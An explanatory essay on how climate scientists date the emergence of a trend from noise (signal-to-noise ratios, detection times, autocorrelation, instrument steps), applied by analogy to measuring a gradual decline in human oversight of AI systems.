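# Time of emergence: how climate science dates a detectable trend, and how late a decline in human oversight of AI could first be measured

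## What a time of emergence measures, and the question it raises about AI

In climate science, the time of emergence is the year in which a change driven by an outside cause, such as the rise in greenhouse gases, becomes distinguishable from the climate's ordinary fluctuations. Researchers have estimated it for temperature, rainfall, drought, regional sea level and the areas where particular crops will grow. Planners can use these estimates to judge when local conditions will leave the range people are used to, and scientists can use them to judge how long a record they need to tell whether anything has changed.

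The same difficulty arises with any slow trend in a noisy record, and a decline in human oversight of artificial intelligence may be one. As people hand more work to AI systems, they may check that work less often and may lose the ability to check it at all. If such a decline is under way or begins soon, how late might it first become measurable?

### Signal and noise

Suppose a town's average July temperature varies from year to year around its long-run mean with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1°C, and greenhouse gases then begin to warm its Julys by 0.03°C a year. After ten years the warming comes to 0.3°C. But even before the warming began, a July at least 1°C above the mean came along about every six years, if the variation follows a bell curve, so nobody could pick out the 0.3°C by looking at the town's thermometer.

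The warming is the signal and the scatter is the noise. Dividing the signal by the standard deviation of the noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio, or S/N, which in this town stands at 0.3 after ten years. For a steady trend the waiting time follows directly:

years to emergence = threshold × noise ÷ yearly change

The ratio therefore reaches 1 after about 33 years and 2 after about 67. Suppose a tropical town warms more slowly, by 0.02°C a year, but its Julys vary by only 0.3°C. Its ratio would reach 2 after 30 years, when it had warmed by 0.6°C. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real pattern. In *Chapter 1* of the 2021 climate science assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, Chen, Rojas and colleagues report that the Arctic has both the largest warming and the largest year-to-year swings. Tropical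 regions have warmed less than most, yet the change there is easier to see.

The example assumed a value for the noise. In practice, climate scientists have to estimate it, and they have no temperature records from a twentieth century without human greenhouse gas emissions. They instead use a control run, a climate model simulation that leaves out human influence, and treat the year-to-year scatter in that simulation as the noise.

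Climate scientists also use ensembles, which are sets of simulations of the same period that differ in their starting conditions or in the model used. When only the starting conditions differ, every run has the same outside causes but its own weather. The average across the runs approximates the signal, and the spread between them measures the noise. Chen and colleagues give an example with 100 runs of a single model, all with identical greenhouse gases. British summers warm between 2011 and 2021 in some runs and cool in others, and chance can hide a regional trend for more than 20 years. The heat stored in the ocean, by contrast, rises at nearly the same rate in every run.

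Hawkins and Sutton (2012), in *Time of emergence of climate signals*, defined the time of emergence as the first year in which S/N crosses a chosen threshold, such as 1 or 2, and took their noise from control runs. They measured change against noise, rather than in degrees, because natural and human systems have adapted to local variability, so serious damage tends to come when conditions move outside it. Some researchers also require the signal to persist after it first crosses the threshold. Mahlstein (2012), for example, tested each location again in the following decades.

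The IPCC has adopted the idea, and its glossary, *Annex VII* (2021), cites Hawkins and Sutton for the term. Chen and colleagues ask scientists to state the signal-to-noise ratio whenever they can ("emerged at the level of S/N >2") instead of saying only whether a signal has emerged. They conclude with high confidence that warming since 1850–1900 has emerged over virtually all land regions.

### A change, its detection and its cause

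In the 1930s two researchers, J. B. Kincer and G. S. Callendar, noted that temperatures were rising. It was unclear then whether this was the start of a long trend or a natural fluctuation. According to the IPCC, scientists have detected the global warming signal unequivocally only since its 2001 assessment, nearly seventy years after Kincer's paper.

A change can exist for decades before anyone can detect it. The IPCC glossary defines detection as demonstrating that something has changed in a defined statistical sense, "without providing a reason for that change". A change usually counts as detected if internal variability alone would be unlikely to produce it, for example with a probability below 10%. A failed test does not establish whether the trend is absent or too small for the record to resolve.

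Detection and emergence are closely related but can give different dates. *Quantifying the Lead Time Required for a Linear Trend to Emerge* points out that a fixed signal-to-noise ratio does not correspond to any particular level of statistical significance. A ratio of 2 describes how far the signal has moved relative to the noise, while a trend test also accounts for the number of readings. The test's counterpart to the time of emergence is the detection time, which is the length of record a trend of a given size needs to pass the test.

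Attribution means working out how much each of several possible causes contributed to a detected change. Hawkins and Sutton call detection a necessary step towards attribution, but it is not enough on its own. Crop yields, for example, respond to new farming technology and prices as well as to the weather. Before attributing any part of a change in yields to warming, a researcher has to estimate how yields would have changed without it.

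The same problem is worse in records of human oversight. If officials in an agency review fewer decisions than they did five years ago, the reason may be AI, but it may also be a hiring freeze, a lighter caseload or a new rule about what counts as a review. Nobody has a control run for the agency, which would be a simulation of it in which AI was never introduced.

### How human influence could erode

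*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that such a decline could happen slowly. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

They start by asking why these systems serve human interests at all. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that the systems depend on people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a soldier or an official can refuse an order. If AI comes to do these jobs better or more cheaply, the systems will no longer need people, and people will lose the leverage this dependence gave them.

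Each decision to delegate to AI can make sense to whoever makes it. A company that insists on close human oversight of its AI systems loses ground to a competitor that does not, and governments feel similar pressure from rival states. Meanwhile, the economy may grow quickly and people may become richer, so the familiar measures of success look healthy while human influence shrinks. This decline need not involve any single identifiable event, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could eventually become effectively irreversible.

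They consider the objection that people would notice and coordinate to stop it. They answer that people might not, because the means of resistance come under the same pressure. Companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion, and a government funded by taxes from AI firms has less reason to listen to its citizens. This answer is mostly about coordination. On noticing, they say that prosperity can mask the process, call for work to detect and quantify it, and propose some metrics. They leave open how many years noticing would take.

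*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) comes closer to that question. It warns that subtle decreases in human control might go undetected until people have ceded authority, and it suggests that methods like time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies (which measure the same subjects repeatedly) might reveal the loss in time. Nobody appears to have published a time of emergence for human oversight. Any date offered today is only illustrative, because it rests on assumed rates of decline and assumed noise.

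The argument also deserves less weight because it is a chain of plausible incentives with little measurement so far to support it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, describes earlier empirical work on AI and human empowerment as limited.

### Why oversight might hold up or improve

People can delegate a task without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that individually reasonable decisions to delegate could together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. But it also observes that people routinely delegate while keeping the means to change objectives, rules and authority. A company that hands its payroll to software has given up little control if it can still correct or replace the software.

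AI may also make checking easier. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider the special case in which AI takes over part of the work of AI research itself. They list several ways in which oversight could gain:

- Researchers whose routine coding AI has taken over could spend the time on oversight.
- AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, which can make it easier to audit than the equivalent human work.
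- Automated tools might catch errors more cheaply or more reliably than people do.
- Constant monitoring, which human employees would not accept, is feasible for AI agents.
- More capable systems might make fewer mistakes, which would reduce the amount of oversight needed.

They offer a comparison with programming languages. When developers moved from assembly code, which spells out individual machine operations, to higher-level languages, they stopped seeing much of the detail but could write more complex software that still behaved roughly as intended.

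Chan and colleagues also list opposing possibilities. The freed hours might go into building more powerful systems. AI-produced research might be too hard for people to follow. Researchers who no longer do the hands-on work might lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. They propose focusing on the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. They do not claim to know whether AI will widen or narrow it.

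Much of the disagreement is about whether people can tell when the AI tools that help them with review are wrong. A fall in the hours people spend on review may be a sign of progress if they can, but it is a loss if they cannot, and a record of hours alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

### AI dependence and its two sides

AI dependence means reliance on AI to the point where doing without it has become costly or impossible. It has two sides that researchers can measure. Oversight exercised is how often and how thoroughly people check, correct or stop what AI systems do. Oversight capacity is whether people could still do the work, or judge it, without the AI. (Chan and colleagues use "oversight capacity" more broadly, to include monitoring tools and available staff.)

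Effective oversight requires people to have the capacity to oversee and to exercise it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They add that to intervene, an overseer must understand enough to see that action is needed and have enough control to take it. One of their examples is an AI tool that checks hospital brain scans for bleeding. A radiologist who could read the scans unaided but has stopped looking closely has the capacity for oversight but does not exercise it. A younger colleague who dutifully opens every scan, but learned the job with the tool always on, may exercise oversight without being able to catch the tool's mistakes.

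Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe pressures that reduce both the oversight people exercise and their capacity to exercise it. People who must approve one step after another for an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence, develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Extended use of automation also wears away their skills and critical thinking. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already identified it as an "irony of automation" that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its human operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues are arguing a position, and they describe some of the evidence on AI agents as early, but they can draw on a long record of research on automation.

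Simple counts can miss a decline on either side. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that military officers approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly checking one demographic characteristic. A log of those approvals would show a human decision in every case. The definition of oversight exercised therefore includes thoroughness as well as frequency.

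### Why the date of first measurement matters

A late measurement could do harm because people may not be able to restore oversight whenever they choose. A manager can order fuller reviews tomorrow, but skilled reviewers take years to train. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills as soon as they foresee that AI will take over a task, so the capacity for oversight could begin to fall before the automation arrives.

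Unlike warming, a decline in oversight can leave the people who would have to notice it less able to do so. Thermometers stay as accurate as before when the climate warms, although warming is melting some of the glaciers that scientists use to study past climates.

Suppose that caseworkers in a benefits office fully re-examine 60% of the decisions that an AI system drafts, and that this share ordinarily varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Suppose also that the share then declines steadily, and that the spread of AI is the only cause. With a threshold of 2 standard deviations, the decline emerges when the share has fallen by 10 points, to 50%. That takes two years at 5 points a year, and five years at 2 points a year. The share falls by the same amount in both cases, but in the slower one, five annual intakes of new caseworkers may have joined without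 ever deciding a claim unaided, and nobody could tell that from the record of reviews.

The office would also have to wait to see whether its response had worked. The IPCC also uses "emergence" for the time when the effect of cutting emissions should become visible, because a recovery has to exceed the same noise as the original change. If the office raised its review rate by 2 points a year from its lowest level, it would need another five years to detect the improvement at the same threshold.

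## Choosing the signal, the noise and the threshold

The dates for the benefits office depended on assumed values for its normal review rate, the yearly variation in that rate and the threshold. Climate scientists have to decide how to obtain the equivalent values, and reasonable decisions can move a date by decades. Hawkins and Sutton explained each of their decisions in their 2012 study, which makes it a good example of what each one does.

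### From a climate model to a date

Hawkins and Sutton dated the emergence of warming in surface air temperature across the globe, separately for each of 15 climate models. For each model, they used one simulation of 1950 to 2099 under each of three future emissions scenarios. A single simulation includes year-to-year jumps from its own weather, so they had to separate these from the warming.

They did this by borrowing the shape of the warming from the global average, where much of the local weather cancels out. They smoothed each model's global temperature with a gentle curve and then regressed the local temperature on it, which means finding the straight-line relationship that fits best:

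S(t) = αT(t) + β

T(t) is the smoothed global temperature in year t, and α is the number of degrees the place warms for each degree of global warming. The constant β sets the zero point. Hawkins and Sutton measured all changes from the 1986–2005 average, because they thought the recent past mattered most to people adapting to the climate.

The method assumes that local temperature keeps rising in proportion to global temperature. This assumption has worked well for the past, but Hawkins and Sutton warn that it may fail if the effects of greenhouse gases and aerosols (fine airborne particles, many of which cool the climate) stop changing together. They also checked how much the weather in a single simulation could still shift the emergence date. Across ten simulations with one model, the dates for their three test regions had a standard deviation of less than three years.

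For the noise, they took the year-to-year standard deviation of seasonal or annual averages in each model's control run.

Noise estimates from control runs can be wrong, though. In the northern regions outside the tropics, temperatures varied up to 20% more in the models than in observations. If warming is steady, overestimating the noise by 20% makes the estimated time to emergence 20% too long.

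### Why the dates spread over decades

Based on the models' median dates under the A1B emissions scenario, many tropical regions passed an S/N of 1 within about a decade of the study and an S/N of 2 before 2030. Many places outside the tropics did not pass 2 until after 2060.

These dates varied widely between models. In each of the three land regions that Hawkins and Sutton examined closely, the dates spanned at least 30 years, and in some regions as many as 60. This was partly because the models simulated different rates of warming. By 2040, their signals differed by more than 3°C in some high-latitude regions. The noise also differed between models, by up to a factor of three, though fewer people had recognised this. Under steady warming, a signal takes three times as long to emerge if the noise is three times as large, so 20 years would become 60.

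To test whether differences in signal or in noise mattered more, Hawkins and Sutton gave every model the median noise, then repeated the exercise with the median signal. Neither change consistently narrowed the range of dates. Agreement on the rate of warming would therefore not have settled when the warming would emerge.

The scenario with the lowest emissions, B1, gave later dates, as expected, but also spread them much further apart. To see why, suppose two models both show a region warming by 0.04°C a year, but with noise of 0.4°C in one and 0.6°C in the other. S/N reaches 2 after 20 years in the first model and 30 in the second. At half that warming rate, it takes 40 and 60 years, so the gap doubles from 10 years to 20.

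The same arithmetic applies to human oversight of AI, so a slower decline gives a wider range of emergence dates for a given uncertainty about the noise.

Hawkins and Sutton tried expressing emergence as an amount of global warming instead of a year. This removed much of the dependence on emissions, because a slower rise reaches the same temperature later, but the models still differed widely.

### What counts as noise

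Earlier studies, including the IPCC's 2007 assessment, measured noise as the variability of 20-year averages. Warm and cool years partly cancel within each average, so the noise is smaller and the estimated emergence dates are earlier. If every year were independent of the last, the standard deviation of 20-year averages would be 22% of that of single years (1 divided by the square root of 20). In the town from the previous section, where July temperatures vary by 1°C and rise by 0.03°C a year, S/N would then reach 2 after 15 years instead of 67. The actual reduction in noise is smaller, since warm years tend to come in runs.

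Hawkins and Sutton preferred annual noise because they thought it more relevant to adaptation. A farmer has to get through each year's weather, and the 20 years in an average may include several failed harvests. Long averages also involve a delay, because the 20-year average centred on year 15 requires data up to about year 25.

Giorgi and Bi (2009), in *The Time Of Emergence (TOE) of precipitation change Hot-spots*, used a different kind of noise, the standard deviation between models. They averaged the rainfall changes that a group of models projected, and dated emergence to when this average would exceed the noise and stay above it. They did this for 14 regions that stood out for their projected changes in rainfall. Six, including the Mediterranean, emerged in the early decades of this century, and three around the middle. The other five, among them the Amazon basin and the western United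 States, emerged late in the century or beyond it.

The spread between models includes some ordinary variability, but also differences in how strongly rainfall responds to greenhouse gases. Suppose one model projects a 5% fall in a region's rainfall and another a 25% fall, and rainfall in both varies by only 2% from year to year. Each model has a clear signal, but the average fall of 15% barely exceeds the standard deviation between the two models, 14%.

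Hawkins and Sutton argue for separating natural variability from disagreement between models, because only the first is a basic property of the climate. This seems right for anyone asking when a change will become visible. Better models could bring Giorgi and Bi's dates forward without any change in the rain. Giorgi and Bi's measure is more useful to a planner who wants to know when the projections are consistent enough to act on. Researchers may also disagree about how fast human oversight will decline, but that disagreement is separate from how much an office's review rate varies in an ordinary year.

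### How high to set the threshold

A higher threshold takes longer to reach but marks a more drastic change. Hawkins, Frame and colleagues name each threshold in *Observed Emergence of the Climate Change Signal* (2020), partly following earlier work. If temperatures follow a bell curve, each threshold also implies how rare a year as warm as the new average was in the old climate.

| S/N | Description | How often the old climate had a year this warm |
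|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfamiliar | About every 6 years |
| 2 | Unusual | About every 44 years |
| 3 | Unknown | About every 740 years |
| 5 | Inconceivable | About every 3 million years |

Hawkins gives the last of these figures in *From the familiar to the unknown*. It is best read as "practically never", because no temperature record is long enough to check whether temperatures still follow a bell curve that far from the mean.

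The IPCC's 2013 assessment used a signal-to-noise threshold of 1 when it mapped future emergence in 37 models. A reader of Hawkins's *Time of emergence of a warming signal* (2013) asked whether the signal needed to exceed two standard deviations to be significant. Hawkins replied that the threshold was not necessarily about detecting a change and could also mark where a change might start to have larger impacts. The right threshold therefore depends on what the date is for. A ratio of 1 can be a sensible warning level for a crop without being strong evidence of a trend.

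Some tests detect a change before S/N reaches 1. Mahlstein, Hegerl and Solomon (2012), in *Emerging local warming signals in observational data*, compared the full range of summer temperatures in 1920–1949 with the range in later 30-year periods. By 2010 the range had shifted significantly at about 40% of the tropical land locations with data, and at about 20% of those outside the tropics. They also applied Hawkins and Sutton's method to the same summers and found that S/N had not yet passed 1 at any of these locations.

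Summers had become cooler, not warmer, at 22% of the places where the more sensitive test found a change. Mahlstein and colleagues attributed some of these cases to sparse station data and others to the end of an unusually warm spell around the North Atlantic.

### Large areas and small ones

Averaging over space reduces noise much as averaging over time does. One valley may have a warm year while another has a cool one, and averaging the two cancels part of the fluctuation but keeps the shared warming. As Hawkins and Sutton point out, warming will therefore generally emerge earlier in a region's average temperature than in the temperature of a typical place within it.

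Differences in grid cell size could have distorted Hawkins and Sutton's maps. On an ordinary latitude-longitude grid, cells near the poles cover less ground than those in the tropics, so they might look noisier and emerge later for that reason alone. Hawkins and Sutton repeated the noise calculation with cells of roughly equal area and found only small differences.

The effect of area is easier to see in observed temperatures. *Early and widespread emergence of regional warming* (Shaw and Lenssen, 2025) compared observed warming trends with the trends that occur by chance in control runs, allowing for errors in both the models and the observations. Warming had emerged over more than half of the world's land by 2000 when measured over the large regions used in IPCC reports, and by 2010 when measured over grid cells five degrees across.

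The date for a region does not apply to each town in it, however. Similarly, a government that pools the review rates of fifty benefits offices might detect a shared decline years before any single office could, provided that the offices do not all fluctuate together. But it could not tell from the pooled rate which offices had declined most.

### Measuring from what people are used to

Hawkins and Sutton's reference period, 1986–2005, leaves out all the warming that came before it. Other researchers start from the late nineteenth century. Estrada, Kim and Perron (2021) let the starting year vary in *Anthropogenic influence in observed regional warming trends* to find out how quickly the climate moves away from what a society is prepared for. They argue that infrastructure, energy use and the temperatures people find comfortable depend more on recent experience than on the climate's long-term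 natural variability.

They define the "social time of emergence" as the first year in which

warming since the reference year ≥ B × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of observed temperatures around the warming trend, and B is the threshold, usually 2. Subtracting the reference year gives what they call the "time to adapt".

Starting from 1880, most parts of the world took about a century to reach a threshold of 2. Starting from 1960, most bands of latitude took two or three decades. China and Brazil took 28 years, while Germany and the United Kingdom took 57. Starting from 2020, most places would take 10 to 20 years if emissions stayed high. In a scenario consistent with the Paris Agreement's goals, most would not reach the threshold this century.

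Estrada and colleagues use the same σ for every starting year. The time to adapt therefore shrinks because warming speeds up, not because people have become used to a narrower range of temperatures.

Recent experience is a reasonable baseline for asking how much people must adapt, but it can hide a slow loss if the baseline keeps moving. In the benefits office example, the review rate falls by 2 points a year. Measured from the original 60%, the fall reaches the 10-point threshold after five years. If managers instead compare each year with the average of the previous five, the trend never puts the current year more than 6 points below that average, so it never reaches the threshold, even when the rate has fallen to 20%.

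### Comparing the forecasts with the record

The world has now warmed enough for scientists to look for emergence without a climate model. Hawkins and colleagues used the same kind of regression as the 2012 study but applied it to observed temperatures, and they defined the noise as the variation the regression didn't explain. One of their examples is Oxford, where annual temperature records go back to 1814. Oxford has warmed by 1.45°C for each degree of global warming, and by 2018 the world had warmed by 1.19°C since 1850–1900, which gives a signal of about 1.72°C. The noise is 0.54°C, so S/N is 3.2. A year that is average in Oxford now would have been very rare in the late nineteenth century.

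Hawkins and colleagues found a signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) above 3 over more than half of the world's land, and above 5 in large parts of the tropics. The pattern broadly matches what models had projected, although some regions differ, especially in the oceans. Parts of the North Atlantic have barely warmed, probably because changes in ocean circulation have cooled them. Hawkins and colleagues also note that in 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues predicted that S/N would exceed 3 in large parts of the tropics by the 2010s, with lower values over land at high latitudes.

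*Early onset of significant local warming in low latitude countries* (Mahlstein, Knutti and Solomon, 2011) projected that local warming would exceed past variability in many tropical countries either immediately or within two decades. A year later, Mahlstein, Hegerl and Solomon examined summer observations and found a very similar pattern, except for unexpectedly early changes in northern Europe and Greenland.

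The IPCC's 2021 assessment included a map of observed emergence, based on annual temperatures averaged over large regions and a threshold of 2. There are two versions of the map, each using a separate temperature dataset, so that readers can see where the choice of data changes the date. The 2013 map of future emergence used a threshold of 1 and half-year averages, so a difference in date between the two maps does not necessarily mean that a forecast was wrong.

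The studies also measured warming from different baselines. Hawkins and Sutton used 1986–2005, while the 2020 study used 1850–1900. A tropical region could have emerged in the 1980s relative to the earlier baseline but not be due to emerge until the 2020s relative to the later one. The observations therefore support the forecasts of which regions would emerge first much better than they support any particular forecast year.

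Chance also affects the year of emergence. In a 2014 analysis of observed temperatures on the blog Climate Lab Book, Hawkins found that neighbouring areas could emerge more than a decade apart just because their random warm and cool spells fell at different times. Readers objected that the smooth curve he used as the signal was arbitrary, and that a more flexible curve would leave less noise and so give earlier dates. Hawkins agreed that any such choice is somewhat arbitrary. A simpler curve moved the dates earlier in some regions and later in others, but the tropics still emerged first.

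### Why a small change can emerge first

A region with less temperature variability emerges before a faster-warming one if the ratio of their noise levels is larger than the ratio of their warming rates. Suppose a northern region warms three times as fast as a tropical one, but its temperature varies five times as much. Its S/N grows at three-fifths of the tropical rate, so it takes two-thirds longer to reach the same threshold. By then it has warmed five times as much as the tropical region had when it crossed that threshold.

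A strong enough signal can emerge first despite greater noise. Hawkins and Sutton found that the warmer half of the year emerged before the colder half in most northern regions outside the tropics. In the central Arctic, however, the colder half emerged five to ten years earlier, mainly because it warmed much more. Similarly, Hawkins and colleagues found that the increase in extreme rainfall is emerging faster than the increase in average rainfall in some parts of the United Kingdom.

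A large loss can therefore take longer to detect in a noisy record than a small loss does in a quiet one. Suppose the benefits office also tests its caseworkers each year on claims they must decide without AI. The average score normally varies by 12 points and is now falling by 3 points a year. With a threshold of 2, that decline takes eight years to emerge, and by then scores have dropped 24 points. The fall in reviews emerges after five years, at 10 points. Between the fifth and eighth years, the office could show that its caseworkers were checking less, but not that they had become less able to check.

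## Calculating how many years of data a trend needs

A researcher needs to know the rate of change to calculate an emergence date from a signal-to-noise ratio. Climate scientists can approximate this rate by averaging many simulations. An ozone station or a benefits office has only one record, so researchers must estimate the trend from the same noisy readings. The detection time is how long it takes for that estimate to become precise enough to detect the trend.

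### The error in a fitted slope

Suppose a station takes one reading a year for n years, and a researcher fits the straight line that runs closest to the readings. The slope of the line is the estimated trend. It is rarely exactly right, because a few unusually high readings near the end of the record tilt the line up, and a few near the beginning tilt it down. The typical size of this mistake is the standard error of the slope. If each reading scatters independently around the true line with standard deviation σ, then

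standard error = σ ÷ √(sum of squared time gaps)

where each time gap is the number of years between a reading and the middle of the record. For n yearly readings the sum is (n³ − n)/12, or roughly n³/12. With m readings a year there are m times as many terms, and the sum is roughly mn³/12. This gives

standard error ≈ σ × √(12/m) ÷ n^(3/2)

A longer record reduces the error in the trend because it contains more readings and spreads them over more time, so the same scatter tilts the fitted line less. Doubling its length cuts the error by a factor of 2.8.

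But readings often resemble the ones just before them. For example, a warm month tends to follow another warm month. This is called autocorrelation, and φ is the correlation between one reading and the next. When φ is 0, the readings are independent, and when it is close to 1, they drift slowly up and down. The usual model assumes that each reading's deviation from the trend line equals φ times the previous deviation plus a new random shock. Runs of high or low readings then look like short trends, and the trend's standard error grows by a factor of about √((1+φ)/(1−φ)).

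Suppose the researcher wants the true trend, ω per year, to be z times as large as the standard error. Setting ω equal to z standard errors and solving for n gives the detection time in years:

n = [zσ × √(12/m) × √((1+φ)/(1−φ)) ÷ ω]^(2/3)

The power of 2/3 appears because the standard error is proportional to 1/n^(3/2). Halving the noise or doubling the trend shortens the wait by 37%.

Two published formulas are special cases of this one. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, used monthly readings and a z of 3.3. With m = 12, the term √(12/m) equals 1 and drops out:

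n = [3.3 × σ/ω × √((1+φ)/(1−φ))]^(2/3)

They credit the result to Tiao, Reinsel and colleagues (1990), in *Effects of autocorrelation and temporal sampling schemes on estimates of trend*. Li, Thompson and colleagues gave a simpler version in *Quantifying the Lead Time Required for a Linear Trend to Emerge*, for yearly readings with no autocorrelation and a z of 2. The constants then combine to (2√12)^(2/3), or about 3.6:

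n ≈ 3.6 × (σ/ω)^(2/3)

### The chance of missing a real trend

The two formulas use different values of z because they allow for different chances of missing a real trend. Both use the common rule that a trend counts as detected when its estimated slope is at least two standard errors from zero. If there is no trend, this rule gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

When there is a trend, the estimated slope scatters around the true one. If the true slope is exactly two standard errors, the estimate falls below the detection threshold of two standard errors about half the time. A z of 2 therefore gives a power (the probability of detecting a real trend) of about 50%. For 90% power, the true slope has to be 1.3 standard errors above the threshold, because 90% of a bell curve lies above the point 1.3 standard deviations below its mean. Adding 2 and 1.3 gives the 3.3 in Weatherhead and colleagues'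 formula. Raising the power from 50% to 90% lengthens the wait by about 40%.

Ecologists use the same relationship to plan animal counts. *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends* (Gerrodette, 1987) splits z into the sum of one part for false alarms and one for missed trends, and applies the relationship to aerial counts of sea otters in California. A single count had an error of about 13%. If the otters were increasing by 10% a year, five yearly surveys would detect the increase 72% of the time with one flight each, and 95% of the time with two. For a slower increase, totaling 30% over the five years, one flight a year would detect it only 40% of the time.

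Researchers often leave this calculation out. *Likelihood of societal preparedness for global change* (Vogel, Rosner and Kirshen, 2013) reviewed studies of trends in rivers, sea level, pollution and other natural systems. Most of the studies set the false-alarm rate at 5%, but few considered the chance of missing a trend. The paper points out that in flood planning, a false alarm wastes money on unnecessary defences, whereas a missed trend can leave a town without defences it needs.

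A non-significant result can be mistaken for evidence of stability. A 1988 analysis of northern spotted owls estimated that the population was shrinking by about 4% a year. The decline was not statistically significant, and the analysis concluded that the population might be near equilibrium. Taylor and Gerrodette (1993), in *The Uses of Statistical Power in Conservation Biology*, calculated that if the population really was declining at that rate, the data had at most a 64% chance of revealing the decline, and probably closer to 13%.

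Poor counts can hide even very large changes. Taylor and Martinez (2007), in *Lessons from Monitoring Trends in Abundance of Marine Mammals*, considered populations that halve in 15 years. With the surveys then in use, scientists would have missed 72% of such declines in large whales and 90% in beaked whales, but only 5% in seals and sea lions counted on land.

Low statistical power can also delay emergence dates estimated from simulations. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) looks for the year in which simulated climates with and without sunlight-reflecting particles in the upper atmosphere become distinguishable. It cautions that its small ensemble may have made the estimated years of emergence later.

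### What autocorrelation adds to the wait

Weatherhead and colleagues work through a record whose monthly readings vary by 10% around a trend of 5% a decade, or 0.5% a year. Without autocorrelation, 3.3 × 10 ÷ 0.5 is 66, and 66^(2/3) gives 16.3 years. With φ = 0.5, the wait rises to 23.4 years. (That figure comes from their exact expression for the error. The approximate formula gives about two months more.)

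Ignoring the autocorrelation would make a monitoring programme seven years too short. After 16.3 years, a correct test would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting the trend, instead of the intended 90%. A test that wrongly treated the readings as independent would understate the error and could make a trend look significant when it was not.

Taking readings more often helps much less than it seems to, because readings closer together are more alike. Suppose the station with φ = 0.5 between months switches to weekly readings of the same slowly varying quantity. It now has more than four times as many readings, but the correlation between neighbouring readings rises to about 0.85, so the wait shortens by only about 1%. Tiao and colleagues similarly found that, for monthly averages of daily readings, the precision of the trend depended critically on autocorrelation between months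 and hardly at all on how many days the station sampled.

The noise figure also has to match the spacing of the readings. If months are independent, yearly averages vary by 10% ÷ √12, or 2.9%, and the yearly version of the formula then gives the same 16.3 years. Using the monthly 10% in the yearly version would give 37 years.

Noise and autocorrelation vary from place to place, so the choice of site affects how many years of data a trend needs. Weatherhead and colleagues compared 14 American stations that measured ultraviolet radiation. The time needed to detect a trend of 5% a decade ranged from 15 years in Salt Lake City to 24 in Bismarck, in Des Moines and at Mauna Loa. It was 16 years in Tucson and 20 in Detroit. But ozone thinning was likely to raise ultraviolet radiation faster in Detroit than in Tucson. With the trends they expected at each site, detection would take 26 years in Detroit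 and 30 in Tucson.

These waits depend on estimates of σ and φ, and φ is the harder one to pin down. According to Weatherhead and colleagues, a few years of data give a fairly good estimate of the noise, but a good estimate of φ takes much longer. If the estimate comes from M months of data, the approximate 95% range for the detection time runs from n ÷ e^B to n × e^B, where e is about 2.718 and

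B = 4/(3√M) × √((1+φ)/(1−φ))

For the ozone layer above Tateno in Japan, φ was about 0.32, and a trend of 0.3% a year would take 13.6 years to detect. If the estimate of φ came from two years of data, the range for the detection time would be 9 to 20 years. With five years of data, it would still be 10.8 to 17.3 years. Researchers planning a new programme rarely have even five years of data, so giving a single detection date can suggest far more precision than the data support.

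### A sudden step halfway through

Besides random scatter, long records also contain level shifts, which are sudden, permanent steps in the readings. If a station replaces its instrument or moves to another building, every later reading may be slightly higher or lower than it would have been.

Researchers can subtract the step if they know its size. If they know only when it happened, they have to estimate its size from the same record as the trend, and the two are easy to confuse. In effect, they can no longer compare readings across the step, so they have to estimate the slope on each side separately and combine the results.

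The damage is greatest when the step comes exactly halfway. A record half as long has an error 2.8 times as large. Averaging the slopes from two such halves divides the error by √2, so it ends up twice as large as in an unbroken record. Because the wait grows with the 2/3 power of the error, it lengthens by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 1.59. More generally, if a fraction τ of the record comes before the step, then

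wait with step ÷ wait without step ≈ 1 ÷ [1 − 3τ(1 − τ)]^(1/3)

A step a quarter of the way through the record lengthens the time needed to detect a trend by about 32%. Weatherhead and colleagues give an example in which ultraviolet radiation rises by 1% a year, with typical noise of 10% and φ of 0.2. Detection takes 11.9 years without a step, 15.7 years with one a quarter of the way through, and 18.9 years with one in the middle.

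Ignoring the step is usually worse, because it creates a false trend. In a record without autocorrelation, a step in the middle changes the estimated slope by 1.5 times the step's size divided by the record's length. An unnoticed 3% jump halfway through ten years of readings would therefore look like a rise of 0.45% a year, almost as large as the 0.5% trend in the earlier example.

In Albuquerque, a sudden drop in ultraviolet readings seems to have created a false trend. A straight line through the readings from 1978 to 1990 showed radiation falling by 0.85% a year, about four times the standard error. But the readings also appeared to drop by about 9% in September 1986, and when Weatherhead and colleagues allowed for that drop, the trend became a rise of 0.1% a year, well within the error. Apparent trends in ozone at Huancayo in Peru and in upper-air temperature at Hao in the Pacific also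 almost vanished when they allowed for a step change in each record.

The best remedy is to run the old and new instruments side by side for a while. In a ten-year record with φ = 0.5 and a step of unknown size in the middle, the error is 1.8 times that of an unbroken record. A good comparison of the two instruments can reduce this to 1.2 times. Weatherhead, Harder and colleagues (2017) studied the same problem for successive satellites in *How long do satellites need to overlap?* Merchant, Woolliams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stability Specifications for Climate Data Records* that anyone measuring environmental change should account for the stability of the observations.

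Records of human oversight could have the same problem. An office might change what it counts as a full review, and the resulting step in the data would be harder to correct if the office changed the definition several times.

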